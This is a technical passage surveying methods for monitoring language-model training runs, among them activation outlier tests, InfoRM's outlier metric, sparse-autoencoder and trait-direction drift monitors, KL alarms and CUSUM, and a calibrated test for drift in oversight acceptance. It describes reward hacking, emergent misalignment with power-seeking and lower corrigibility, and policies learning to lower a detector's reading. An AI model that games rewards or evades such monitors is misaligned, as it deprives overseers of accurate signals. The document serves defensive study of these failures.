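A model's activations can reveal changes that do not show in its text or in the probability it assigns to that text. Researchers use activations to answer two questions that are easy to confuse.

To test whether new rollouts are out of distribution for a model, one can run them through a frozen network, such as the reference model, and compare their activations with those for ordinary text. The network never changes, so any difference in activations comes from the text.

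The program can also test whether training has changed how the model represents text. It runs the same passages through each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training, so any difference in activations comes from the network.

For example, rollouts that restate each problem as computer code would produce unusual activations in the frozen reference model, while the policy's activations for an encyclopedia paragraph might barely change. Activations can also change without affecting behavior. If training doubles the values of one internal feature and halves the weights that read it in the next layer, the outputs stay the same. This may be one reason activation change only weakly predicted forgetting in the toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues.

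### Mahalanobis distance

To judge whether a new activation is unusual, a program needs to know how much ordinary activations vary. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account, and computing it takes four steps:

1. Run the frozen network over a large set of ordinary responses and keep one vector for each, such as the activation at the last token.
2. Compute the average vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each value varies and which values rise and fall together.
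3. Run the same network over a new response to get its vector $s$.
4. Compute the distance:

$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

The inverse of the covariance matrix scales each difference by the variation that is normal in that direction.

As an example, take vectors with only two values, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The values have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. One new response has the vector (2, 2) and another has (2, −2). Both are 2.83 units from the average in ordinary, or Euclidean, distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

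$$\frac{4+4-2(0.9)(4)}{1-0.9^2}\approx 4.2,\qquad \frac{4+4+2(0.9)(4)}{1-0.9^2}=80$$

The distances themselves are about 2.1 and 8.9. Neither value in (2, −2) is unusual alone, but the combination almost never occurs in ordinary text.

If the ordinary vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. When each vector has two values, the chance that an ordinary response has a squared distance above $D^2$ is $e^{-D^2/2}$. This chance is 12 percent for (2, 2) and about $4\times10^{-18}$ for (2, −2). A test at the 1 percent level flags any squared distance above 9.2.

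The threshold has to rise with the number of values in each vector, because the average squared distance equals that number. For vectors of 80 values, a squared distance of 80 is ordinary. Longer vectors also require more reference text. Many language models use vectors of 4,096 values, and inverting their covariance matrix requires more than 4,096 reference responses. Even then, the estimate of the matrix is noisy, so it often helps to compress the activations first.

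### Nearest-neighbor distance

Mahalanobis distance treats ordinary text as a single cloud around one average, which can fail badly when there are several kinds of ordinary text. Suppose half of the reference responses are code, with vectors close to (−5, 0), and half are prose, with vectors close to (5, 0). The average is (0, 0), where there are no reference responses. A new response at that point has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while typical code and prose score about 1.

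Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem. The program stores all the reference vectors and measures how far a new vector is from the closest one, or from the tenth closest, which is less sensitive to a single odd example. The response at (0, 0) is far from every stored vector, so it gets a high score. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it requires more storage and comparisons, and a few features with large numerical values can dominate the distance. The distance is also not a probability, so a developer has to set the threshold by scoring ordinary responses outside the reference set.

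Ren and colleagues found that distances between activations usually identified unfamiliar articles and sentences better than perplexity did. But their models were not being trained with reinforcement learning, and unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily harmful. The best-developed test of whether activation distance detects reward over-optimization uses the activations of a reward model.

### InfoRM and its outlier test

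An ordinary reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns its last activations into a score. It can learn to score features that only happen to go with good answers, such as length. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added an information bottleneck to discourage this. Their reward model first compresses the text $X$ into a short latent vector $S$, then computes the reward from $S$ alone. With $Y$ standing for which of two responses people preferred, training aims at:

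$$\max\; I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favors latent vectors that predict the preference. The second penalizes latent vectors that retain other details of the text, and $\beta$ here sets the strength of this compression. In practice, training penalizes the latent vector's divergence from a standard normal distribution, which also keeps the vectors close together around zero.

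Miao and colleagues noticed that when a policy over-optimized its reward, many of its responses became outliers in this latent space. They did not see this pattern in reward models without the bottleneck. Their first detector, the Cluster Separation Index, measured how far a policy's responses had moved from those of the starting model.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test. They fit the average and covariance to latent vectors of responses from the starting model, then compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each rollout. The chi-squared distribution gives a probability $p_i$ for each distance, and their Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the $N$ rollouts with a probability below 0.01:

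$$\mathrm{MOP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{p_i<0.01\}$$

If the policy still wrote exactly like the starting model and the normal distribution were a perfect fit, MOP would be about 0.01.

Miao and colleagues tested the metric on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, after training each with PPO on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. To find hacked responses, they gave GPT-4 a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text. They report that for all four models, on 15 datasets, the responses GPT-4 labeled as hacked had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the other rollouts, which stayed close to the starting model's responses.

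MOP, a count of outliers in the latent space, was low early in training and then rose sharply in runs that used an ordinary reward model. In the later stages of those runs, GPT-4's preference for the policy over the starting model fell. This comparison is more informative than the match between MOP and visible outliers, which follows from how MOP is defined. The suggested uses of MOP are early stopping and choosing training settings.

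A developer could use InfoRM only to monitor the policy and train the policy on a different reward, since Miao and colleagues scored rollouts from runs with ordinary reward models in InfoRM's latent space. But training InfoRM requires preference data, which many RLVR projects do not have.

### Why outliers might mean hacking

There is a theoretical reason to expect larger reward errors far from the reference data. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the latent values, $r(x)=\theta^\top h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the latent vector and has an average of zero. If $\hat\theta$ are the learned weights and $\theta^*$ the correct ones, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the error in the reward:

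$$|\hat r(x)-r^*(x)|\;\le\;\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\;\times\;\sqrt{h(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h(x)}$$

The first factor depends on how well the preference data determine the weights and is the same for every response. The second is the Mahalanobis distance. The possible error therefore grows in proportion to this distance, though the actual error for a particular response may be small.

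Miao and colleagues use this setting to prove that subtracting the distance from the reward amounts to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which trains on a cautious estimate of the reward. The proof assumes that the preference data come from the starting model. But in their main experiments, the preference data were Anthropic's published comparisons, while the starting models had been trained on a separate collection of shared chatbot conversations. The proof is still a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the result holds for those runs.

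The choice of distance also mattered. On one of the Llama2-7B tests, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones. Euclidean distances for the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all responses.

### Weak points of the outlier test

The labels are the weakest part of the evidence. GPT-4 checked for known symptoms, so a new kind of exploit could have been labeled normal. GPT-4 also judged which policies were better, so both main checks on MOP are subject to its errors. Human labels for a sample of the outliers and a sample of unflagged rollouts would be stronger evidence.

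The 1 percent threshold is also approximate, partly because Miao and colleagues remove starting-model responses that lie too far from the center before fitting the normal distribution. This filtering makes the remaining data look more normal but makes the estimated spread too small. For example, if the data followed a two-dimensional normal distribution and the filter kept the central 95 percent, the test would flag about 2.1 percent of ordinary responses instead of 1 percent. The researchers also transform the latent vectors further to make hacked responses stand out more. A developer can avoid relying on the theoretical probabilities by scoring a fresh batch of starting-model responses and setting the threshold to flag 1 percent of them.

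A third problem is that the reward depends on the latent vector. A response that gets a much higher reward than anything the starting model wrote must therefore have an unusual vector, even if it is truly better, so MOP could rise in a very successful run. Comparing MOP with a simple alarm on unusually high rewards would show how much the latent space adds to detection.

The latent space also comes from a reward model, whose bottleneck is meant to discard everything that does not affect human preference. An outlier is therefore unusual in the features that determine the reward, which makes MOP a plausible signal for reward over-optimization but a much less natural one for forgetting or illegible reasoning. For example, if the preference data contain no chains of thought, training does not push the reward model to represent whether a chain of thought is readable.

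Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a training penalty, in place of the KL divergence from the starting model. With Llama2-7B and the InfoRM reward, GPT-4 preferred the distance-penalized policy on 57 percent of helpfulness prompts and the KL-penalized policy on 13 percent, with ties on the rest. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30 and 24 percent. MOP stayed low under the new penalty, but this is weak evidence that hacking was absent, because a policy trained against a detector can learn to lower the detector's reading without removing the problem.

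### Energy loss

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), from the same research group, looks for reward hacking in the policy's final layer. The energy of an activation is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and energy loss is the energy entering a layer minus the energy leaving it. The paper found that this loss rises gradually during reinforcement learning and that an excessive rise accompanies reward hacking. It also proposes a version of PPO that penalizes the rise.

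Recording energy loss takes little compute and does not require a special reward model. But the measurement depends on both the policy's network and the text it has just written, so a rise could come from a change in either. Running the starting model on the same rollouts would help separate these causes.

### A shared dictionary for all checkpoints

Tracking one network through training calls for a different method, because the distance between two activation vectors shows that something has changed but not what. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can often interpret a direction, or feature, by looking at the text where it is most active.

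Du and colleagues' main experiment uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has activation vectors of 1,536 values. Their autoencoder has 12,288 features and uses only the 32 strongest for each activation vector. Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint would put the features in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one autoencoder would not correspond to feature 500 in the next. They therefore pool the activations from the starting model and all its checkpoints, train one autoencoder per layer on the pool, and then freeze it. They call this Fixed-SAE Track.

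For each checkpoint $t$, they run the same prompts, take the activation at the last prompt token and average the strength of each feature, $\bar a_f(t)$. The drift of feature $f$ by the final checkpoint $T$ is:

$$\Delta_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0)$$

A positive value means that training strengthened the feature. The text is the same at every checkpoint, so the change comes from the network.

One study followed a 28-layer model's features across 13 checkpoints over 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics. The features changed gradually, and about ten of them accounted for most of the substantial change. The largest drift in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the model's output. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. It weakened features for connecting phrases and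 for the objects and units in the problems.

Du and colleagues measure the overall change with Jaccard overlap, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. It fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716, which they describe as 28 percent turnover. This figure is easy to misread as the share of the original features that training replaced. If the two sets are the same size, that share is about 17 percent, because an overlap of 0.716 means that they have about 83 percent of their features in common.

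### Formatting, and problems the model could already solve

The strengthened features also affect behavior. Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the starting model's activations, without training it, and measured how often it gave a correct answer in the required answer tags and how often it gave a correct answer in any format.

| Model | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format | Uses the answer tags |
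|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The added features reproduced training's effect on the format. The differences in the middle column are within statistical uncertainty, so most of the measured improvement came from putting answers where the checker could find them. About 86 percent of the features' total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. After another 2,000 steps of training at a constant learning rate, accuracy in any format also rose, from 30.0 to 40.8 percent.

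They then tested whether training had taught a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to solve new problems. They found 29 school mathematics problems that the model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the untrained model, it solved every problem at least once, and 23.5 percent of its answers were correct on average.

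This is strong evidence of sharpening on these problems. It does not show that the trained model's reasoning was likely under the original model, because the test counted correct answers and did not compare the solutions. The problems were also fairly easy. On tasks that the original model almost never solves, training might have to produce text that is less likely under that model.

Some of the drift was clearly beneficial. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the features that training weakened most were active on broken characters, stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, misplaced code and endless blank lines. An alarm based only on how much the representations changed would go off when these features weakened.

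Du and colleagues also found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt shifts the features in a similar way to training (rank correlation 0.46). A well-chosen prompt can therefore cause part of the same internal change without updating the model.

### What the shared dictionary misses

The autoencoder's reconstruction missed about half of the variation in the activations, 52 percent at the start of training and 54 percent at the end. This stability suggests that the dictionary worked equally well for all the checkpoints, but a change in the missing half could go unnoticed.

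The activations also come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they cannot show differences that emerge during the response. Du and colleagues found such a difference in another experiment, in a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. The trained model kept these features active throughout a response, but in the starting model they faded as the response went on. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point.

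A fixed set of test prompts can also miss behavior that occurs only on the training prompts. In one heavily trained run, responses to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the policy had learned to write only an answer in tags. On other mathematics problems, the same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic features were stable. Including some training prompts in the test set would be a sensible precaution.

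The method works best after a run, because the dictionary needs activations from all the checkpoints. A developer could instead train the dictionary on the starting model and the first few checkpoints, then use it during the rest of the run. But if training later produced a new feature, the old dictionary might describe it badly or leave it out. A rise in the unexplained share would be a useful warning of this.

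### Trait directions

Researchers can choose a few traits in advance and find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to each, instead of learning thousands of features and interpreting them afterward. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to detect emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that develops after training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice.

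They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that told the model to show it and five that told the model to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. This gave 150 activations with the trait and 150 without it. The direction of trait $t$ is the difference between their averages, scaled to length one:

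$$d_t=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\|}$$

They found these directions once, in the starting model. At each checkpoint $k$, they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations at the last prompt token and measured the movement along each direction:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\big(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

A checkpoint's drift is a list of seven numbers. Nghiem and colleagues trained a statistical model called a random forest to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these numbers, using training runs on four datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6 percent of its scored answers misaligned. They then tested the predictor on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, and 217 of those checkpoints were dangerous.

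| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Persona vectors are also trait directions. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed them in 2025 for monitoring and limiting changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. Monitoring only the "evil" direction caught most dangerous checkpoints but raised far more false alarms than monitoring all seven traits. The choice of traits also mattered, since seven style directions, such as formality and humor, missed 37 percent of dangerous checkpoints and seven random directions missed 44 percent.

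The results are impressive, but they come from supervised fine-tuning, and Nghiem and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open question. The signal may be smaller there, since Elcock and colleagues found that RLVR shifted alignment measures much less than supervised fine-tuning did. The monitor also has to learn from examples of training that went wrong, so a developer using reinforcement learning would need several runs with known harmful results, preferably on the same model.

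Even within supervised fine-tuning, a change of setup could make the monitor unreliable. The main runs used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints. Drift under full training leveled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. On a larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint before it was recalibrated on that model and 16 percent afterward. The monitor also failed on runs that started from a model that was already misaligned.

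It rarely gave an early warning. Of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the misaligned answers crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. Its main advantage is that running 115 prompts and reading the activations takes much less compute than generating and judging many answers at each checkpoint.

### Large drift from harmless training

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether large drift implies danger. They took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question. Then they trained four models on the dangerous answers and, separately, on the safe ones, with the same settings.

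The models gave misaligned answers 7.4 to 26.4 percent of the time after training on the dangerous answers, and at most 0.46 percent of the time after training on the safe ones. Yet safe training caused 72 percent as much drift as dangerous training in Llama, and 65 percent as much in Qwen. A threshold on the size of the drift alone would have little margin for separating harmless runs from harmful ones. The monitor did better because it used all seven numbers. For Llama, the misalignment rate it predicted after safe training was only 21 percent of the rate it predicted after dangerous training.

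### Direction and size

Two checkpoints can be equally far from the starting model but in unrelated directions. If the first coordinate stands for formatting and the second for harmlessness, movements of (3, 0) and (0, −3) have the same size but probably very different consequences. The cosine of the angle between two movements measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, as they are here.

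In the trait experiments, the size of the drift separated dangerous from safe runs more consistently across the four models than its direction, which was unreliable on its own. A single combination of the seven traits, mostly lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking, accounted for 78.6 percent of the variation in drift across the calibration runs. In Llama and Gemma, almost all the datasets moved the model along this combination with a cosine of about 0.98. Training on harmless school mathematics moved these models in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Direction helped more with Mistral and Qwen. Size was not fully reliable either, since two Llama runs with nearly equal movement along the combination had misalignment rates of 4.0 and 29.2 percent.

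Verma concludes instead that, in reinforcement learning, a model's ability depends more on the direction of its internal changes than on their size. The evidence comes from a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Training can fail if the router comes to rely on too few of them. Verma prevented this failure in one run by freezing the router and in another by adding noise to its choices. On a fixed batch of neutral text, activations moved "inward" relative to the starting model in the frozen-router run and "outward" in the noisy-router run. Accuracy on held-out problems was 55.5 percent with the frozen router and 65.0 percent with the noisy one.

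This is a weak basis for an alarm. Inward and outward mean roughly that the activations became smaller or larger, so the measure captures only a small part of how they moved in a space of thousands of dimensions. The average shift in the noisy-router run also changed sign, from +0.026 at step 50 and +0.059 at step 100 to −0.086 at step 125, while accuracy stayed high. Verma interprets the reversal as the model settling into a better state. That may be right, but if an inward shift can occur both in the weaker run and in the later part of the stronger one, a developer cannot use the sign to tell the two cases apart. Verma calls the evidence correlational and notes that nobody has yet changed the direction while keeping everything else fixed.

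A more useful test would compare a run's drift with the drift in earlier runs whose outcomes are known. Du and colleagues provide some evidence on how well this might work. They trained the same model with four reinforcement-learning algorithms and compared the drift of all the features. The rank correlation between algorithms averaged 0.42 and was positive for every pair. Between GRPO and the simpler algorithm REINFORCE, the features that training weakened most had a Jaccard overlap of 0.61, while those it strengthened most had an overlap of only 0.28. Healthy runs therefore drift in partly similar ways, but a developer who changes the algorithm should expect the normal pattern of drift to change as well.

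## Turning the signals into alarms during a training run

The normal pattern of drift depends on the model, the task and the algorithm, so no published number works as an alarm threshold for every run. A developer has to learn what healthy training looks like in their own setup, then decide how far a reading can deviate from that before someone examines the run.

### What to measure, and how often

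KL varies from step to step partly because each training batch contains different prompts. Measuring on the same prompts every time removes this variation. Suppose average KL varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 6 nats, and the KL of responses to a single prompt varies around that prompt's average with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The difference between two measurements then has a standard error of 0.47 nats if each uses 400 fresh prompts, and 0.21 nats if both use the same 400.

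A useful fixed set contains some training prompts, some prompts from older tasks whose scores matter, and passages of ordinary text for tracking likelihoods and activations. The sampling settings also have to stay the same. Held-out tests need to be large. Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At 50 percent accuracy, a score has a standard error of 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

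Entropy, reward and KL take little compute to log at every step, at least in runs that already load the reference model. Slower tests have to run at intervals, and they can miss the change altogether if the intervals are too long. Nghiem and colleagues read their trait directions every 10 steps, which was frequent enough for LoRA but not for full training, where most of the drift happened before the first reading.

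### Thresholds from healthy and failed runs

Setting a threshold requires a definition of failure. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) defines a run as collapsing at a given step if the reward falls below half its value at that step within the next 50 steps and stays there for at least 10 steps. This definition works for crashes but not for reward over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising. To set a threshold for over-optimization, a developer needs runs where the onset of reward hacking is known. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides known onset points for runs in which responses are graded against a rubric.

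A monitor checks a run thousands of times, so the threshold should come from whole runs rather than single steps. One simple method is to set it at the highest reading across $n$ healthy runs. If the next healthy run is comparable to these, its chance of crossing the threshold is $1/(n+1)$. Four healthy runs give a false-alarm rate of one in five, and 19 give one in 20. Applying the threshold to failed runs shows how many it catches.

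Changing the training method can invalidate the threshold even if the signal still works. This is why Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed dangerous checkpoints more often under full training. It still usually ranked them above safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but the scores had shifted relative to the old threshold.

### A fixed ceiling on KL

The simplest rule stops the run when KL passes a fixed ceiling and keeps the last checkpoint below it. The ceiling can be set from earlier runs on the same task, for example at the lowest KL where a held-out score began to fall. Unlike rules that look only for sudden changes, a ceiling catches slow drift.

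Copying a KL ceiling from another project is risky because programs report KL in different ways. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) includes code that prints a warning when KL exceeds 0.5. The code applies this default to several log entries, including TRL's `objective/kl` and `policy/approxkl_avg`, although these two compare the policy with different models. Healthy GRPO runs by Chen and colleagues reached between 2.6 and 70.6 nats per response, so the default would have flagged all of them. If KL is averaged per token instead, 0.5 nats would be a very large drift in a long response.

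A ceiling on KL can also fail when the reference model changes during training. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in successive rounds and measured KL from the previous round's policy. From the first round to the fourth, the final KL fell from 0.310 to 0.066 and the average reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66, while scores on outside agent tasks collapsed.

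### A penalty that adjusts itself

Ziegler and colleagues used KL to control training instead of stopping it. Their controller compares the current KL with a target and changes the penalty coefficient $\beta$ accordingly:

$$e_t=\min\Big(0.2,\;\max\Big(-0.2,\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}-1\Big)\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t+0.1\,e_t\,\beta_t$$

With a target of 8 nats, a reading of 8.4 gives an error of 0.05 and raises $\beta$ by 0.5 percent. A reading of 10 is 25 percent above the target, but the formula caps the error at 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2 percent, the most it can change in one update. This limit keeps a single noisy batch from having much effect. At 2 percent per update, $\beta$ doubles in 35 updates and grows tenfold in about 116.

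KL is a poor alarm when a controller is running, because a reading near the target shows mainly that the controller is working. The value of $\beta$ is more informative. If it keeps rising while KL stays at 8 nats, it is taking an ever stronger penalty to hold the policy there. The controller also doesn't stop the policy from finding a better exploit at the same KL, which is why Kwa and colleagues worry about runs with a KL target.

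### Why a rolling z-score misses slow drift

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a reading lies above a baseline average. The open-source tool rlwatch monitors KL with a z-score, according to its documentation page *KL divergence explosion*. By default, the baseline is the last 100 steps. After a warm-up of 20 steps, the tool issues a warning at 3 standard deviations and a critical alert at 4.5.

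If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, each has a 0.135 percent chance of being more than 3 standard deviations above the true average. An alarm set at that threshold would give about 13 false alarms in 10,000 steps. Estimating the average and standard deviation from 100 readings raises the number to about 18. According to its *Detectors* page, rlwatch by default limits alerts to one per 100 steps at each severity level, which prevents repeated alerts but not isolated false ones.

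The rule behaves very differently when KL rises steadily. Suppose it goes up by $b$ nats at every step and the window covers $n$ steps. The newest reading is about $bn/2$ above the window's average, and the standard deviation of evenly spaced readings is about $bn/\sqrt{12}$. The score is therefore:

$$z\approx\frac{bn/2}{bn/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$$

The slope and the window length cancel out, so a smooth rise never reaches the threshold of 3, however steep it is. The documentation warns that the rolling baseline "will silently follow slow drift". If the rise is noisy, a few readings do cross the threshold, but at most about 7 in 1,000 steps for any slope, and they would be hard to tell from ordinary false alarms.

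Even a sudden jump raises the score only briefly. If KL jumps to a new level and stays there, the new readings enter the baseline and raise its average and standard deviation. After 10 steps, when they make up a tenth of the window, the score has fallen to 3, whatever the size of the jump.

### Fixed baselines and cumulative sums

The documentation also offers a frozen baseline, which stops updating once the first window is full. Suppose KL averages 5 nats in that window with a standard deviation of 0.2, then starts to rise by 0.002 nats per step. Ignoring noise, KL passes the 3-standard-deviation mark of 5.6 nats just after step 300. Under the rolling rule, the score would average about 0.5 throughout.

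A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects the same drift sooner by adding up small excesses. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, from a statistics software company, recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. With $z_t$ as the score against a fixed baseline, the test computes:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The slack $k$ keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. According to SigmaXL, another maker of statistics software, the usual slack is 0.5, which suits detecting a shift of one standard deviation. Its calculator uses a default limit of 5. In the example, the sum starts to grow after step 50, when $z_t$ passes 0.5, and exceeds 5 at step 82. By then, KL has risen by only 0.16 nats.

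Statisticians measure how often such a test gives false alarms by its average run length, the average number of readings before it goes off. With independent normal noise and no drift, this is about 940 steps for a limit of 5 and roughly 19,000 for a limit of 8. In the example, the higher limit delays detection by only eight steps, from step 82 to step 90.

These textbook figures are calculated for healthy readings that vary around a constant, but KL starts at zero and rises even in healthy runs. A baseline frozen after 100 steps would therefore raise an alarm in almost any successful run. Comparing each reading with the average of several healthy runs at the same step works better.

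Healthy runs also differ consistently from each other, since the same settings can produce quite different KL values. A run that stays one standard deviation above the average adds 0.5 to the sum at every step, so it passes a limit of 5 after 11 steps even if nothing is wrong. Like any other threshold, the limit $h$ should therefore be set from the highest sum that each healthy run reaches over its full length.

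### How well alarms predict failure

Evaluating a detector requires at least three figures: how often it flags healthy runs, how many failures it misses, and how long before the harm it gives a warning. A detector can have a good overall detection score and still give no early warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms for failures within single responses. For one model, a rule based on the token limit separated failed responses from normal ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9999, but never gave early warning. A probe of the model's activations had an equally good AUROC and gave early warning of 46 percent of failures.

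Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, ran a similar test on whole training runs. They collected 100 runs that failed through a KL blow-up, reward collapse, lasting loss jump or non-finite values, and matched each with two healthy runs. The sample covered several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning. Each monitor checked the log at up to four points in a run, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. The last two columns give the average share of a run's compute that an automatic stop would save or waste.

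| Monitor | Failures caught | Median warning time (share of run) | Saved per failed run | Wasted per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss spike | 17% | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Boosted trees on curve statistics | 41% | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the log and settings | 36% | 9% | 7% | 15% |

A simple KL threshold caught 51 percent of failures, but that figure is circular because 38 of the 100 runs counted as failures because of their KL. KL blow-ups were hard to predict early. The best numerical detector had an AUROC of 0.58 for them when its data ended 10 percent of the run before the failure, and did worse than chance when the data ended earlier.

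Even the boosted trees, a standard statistical method, would be a poor automatic stop. Stopping runs on their alarms saves 20 percent of a run's compute per failure and wastes 17 percent per healthy run, so it saves compute overall only if more than 46 percent of runs fail. If 10 runs in 100 fail, there will be 22 alarms and about 4 will be correct, so an alarm is a reason to inspect a run but not to end it.

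False alarms also need checking against what happens later in the run. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor flagged five safe checkpoints, all from runs that later became dangerous. These alarms were early rather than wrong, although the monitor seldom gave early warning overall.

### A behavioral test with known error rates

Measurements of held-out behavior need the same kind of calibration. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) develops a test for changes in tendencies such as accepting human oversight. Its question sets include two that cover self-interest and oversight, each with 30 questions in six wordings, and a third with 35 harmful requests. A separate language model classifies each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned answers.

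To check for false alarms, Kaplan had 40 model configurations answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, so there was no real difference to find. Chance alone would make the 95 percent confidence interval exclude zero in about two of the 40 comparisons on each topic. It did so in two comparisons on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests.

Kaplan then measured sensitivity by causing drift on purpose. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,000 medical answers, a chosen fraction of which were subtly harmful, and trained the comparison model on correct answers to the same questions. This separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

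The smallest drift the test would detect 80 percent of the time is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions helps more than using a better judge. However, halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

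How much drift the test found depended heavily on whether reasoning was on. After training on data that was 75 percent harmful, Qwen's self-interest score was 30.4 points lower with reasoning off but only 1.2 points lower with reasoning on, and in the latter case Kaplan could rule out a change of more than 3 points. Averaging over many traits can also hide drift. In a preliminary run across seven traits, the overall score showed no clear change, although self-interest had moved by about 18 points.

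These error rates come from supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. A developer could compare each checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning run with the reference model in the same way, with reasoning on and off, but would have to measure the error rates again. The effect of reasoning might also differ, because Kaplan's training examples contained no reasoning, whereas RLVR changes the reasoning directly.

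### Reading the signals together

A single reading usually has several possible explanations, and other signals can narrow them down. The patterns below follow from the signals' definitions and the cases described so far. They are a guide to what to check first and have not been tested as a classifier.

| Likely explanation | KL | Reference surprisal | Entropy | Reward | Held-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
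| Sharpening | up | steady or down | down | up | steady or up |
| Over-optimization | usually up | often up | either way | up | independent grades for the same task fall |
| Measurement fault | jumps or stays negative | steady | steady | steady | steady |
| Real drift into unfamiliar text | up | up, or very low if the text loops | either way | either way | other tasks or legibility get worse |

The measurement-fault row relies on KL equaling reference surprisal minus entropy when all three cover whole responses. If KL jumps while the other two don't change, the calculation is probably wrong. A mismatch between the inference and training engines can also be an early sign of a real training problem. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that the gap between the engines' probabilities grew noticeably before entropy or gradient norm looked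 abnormal.

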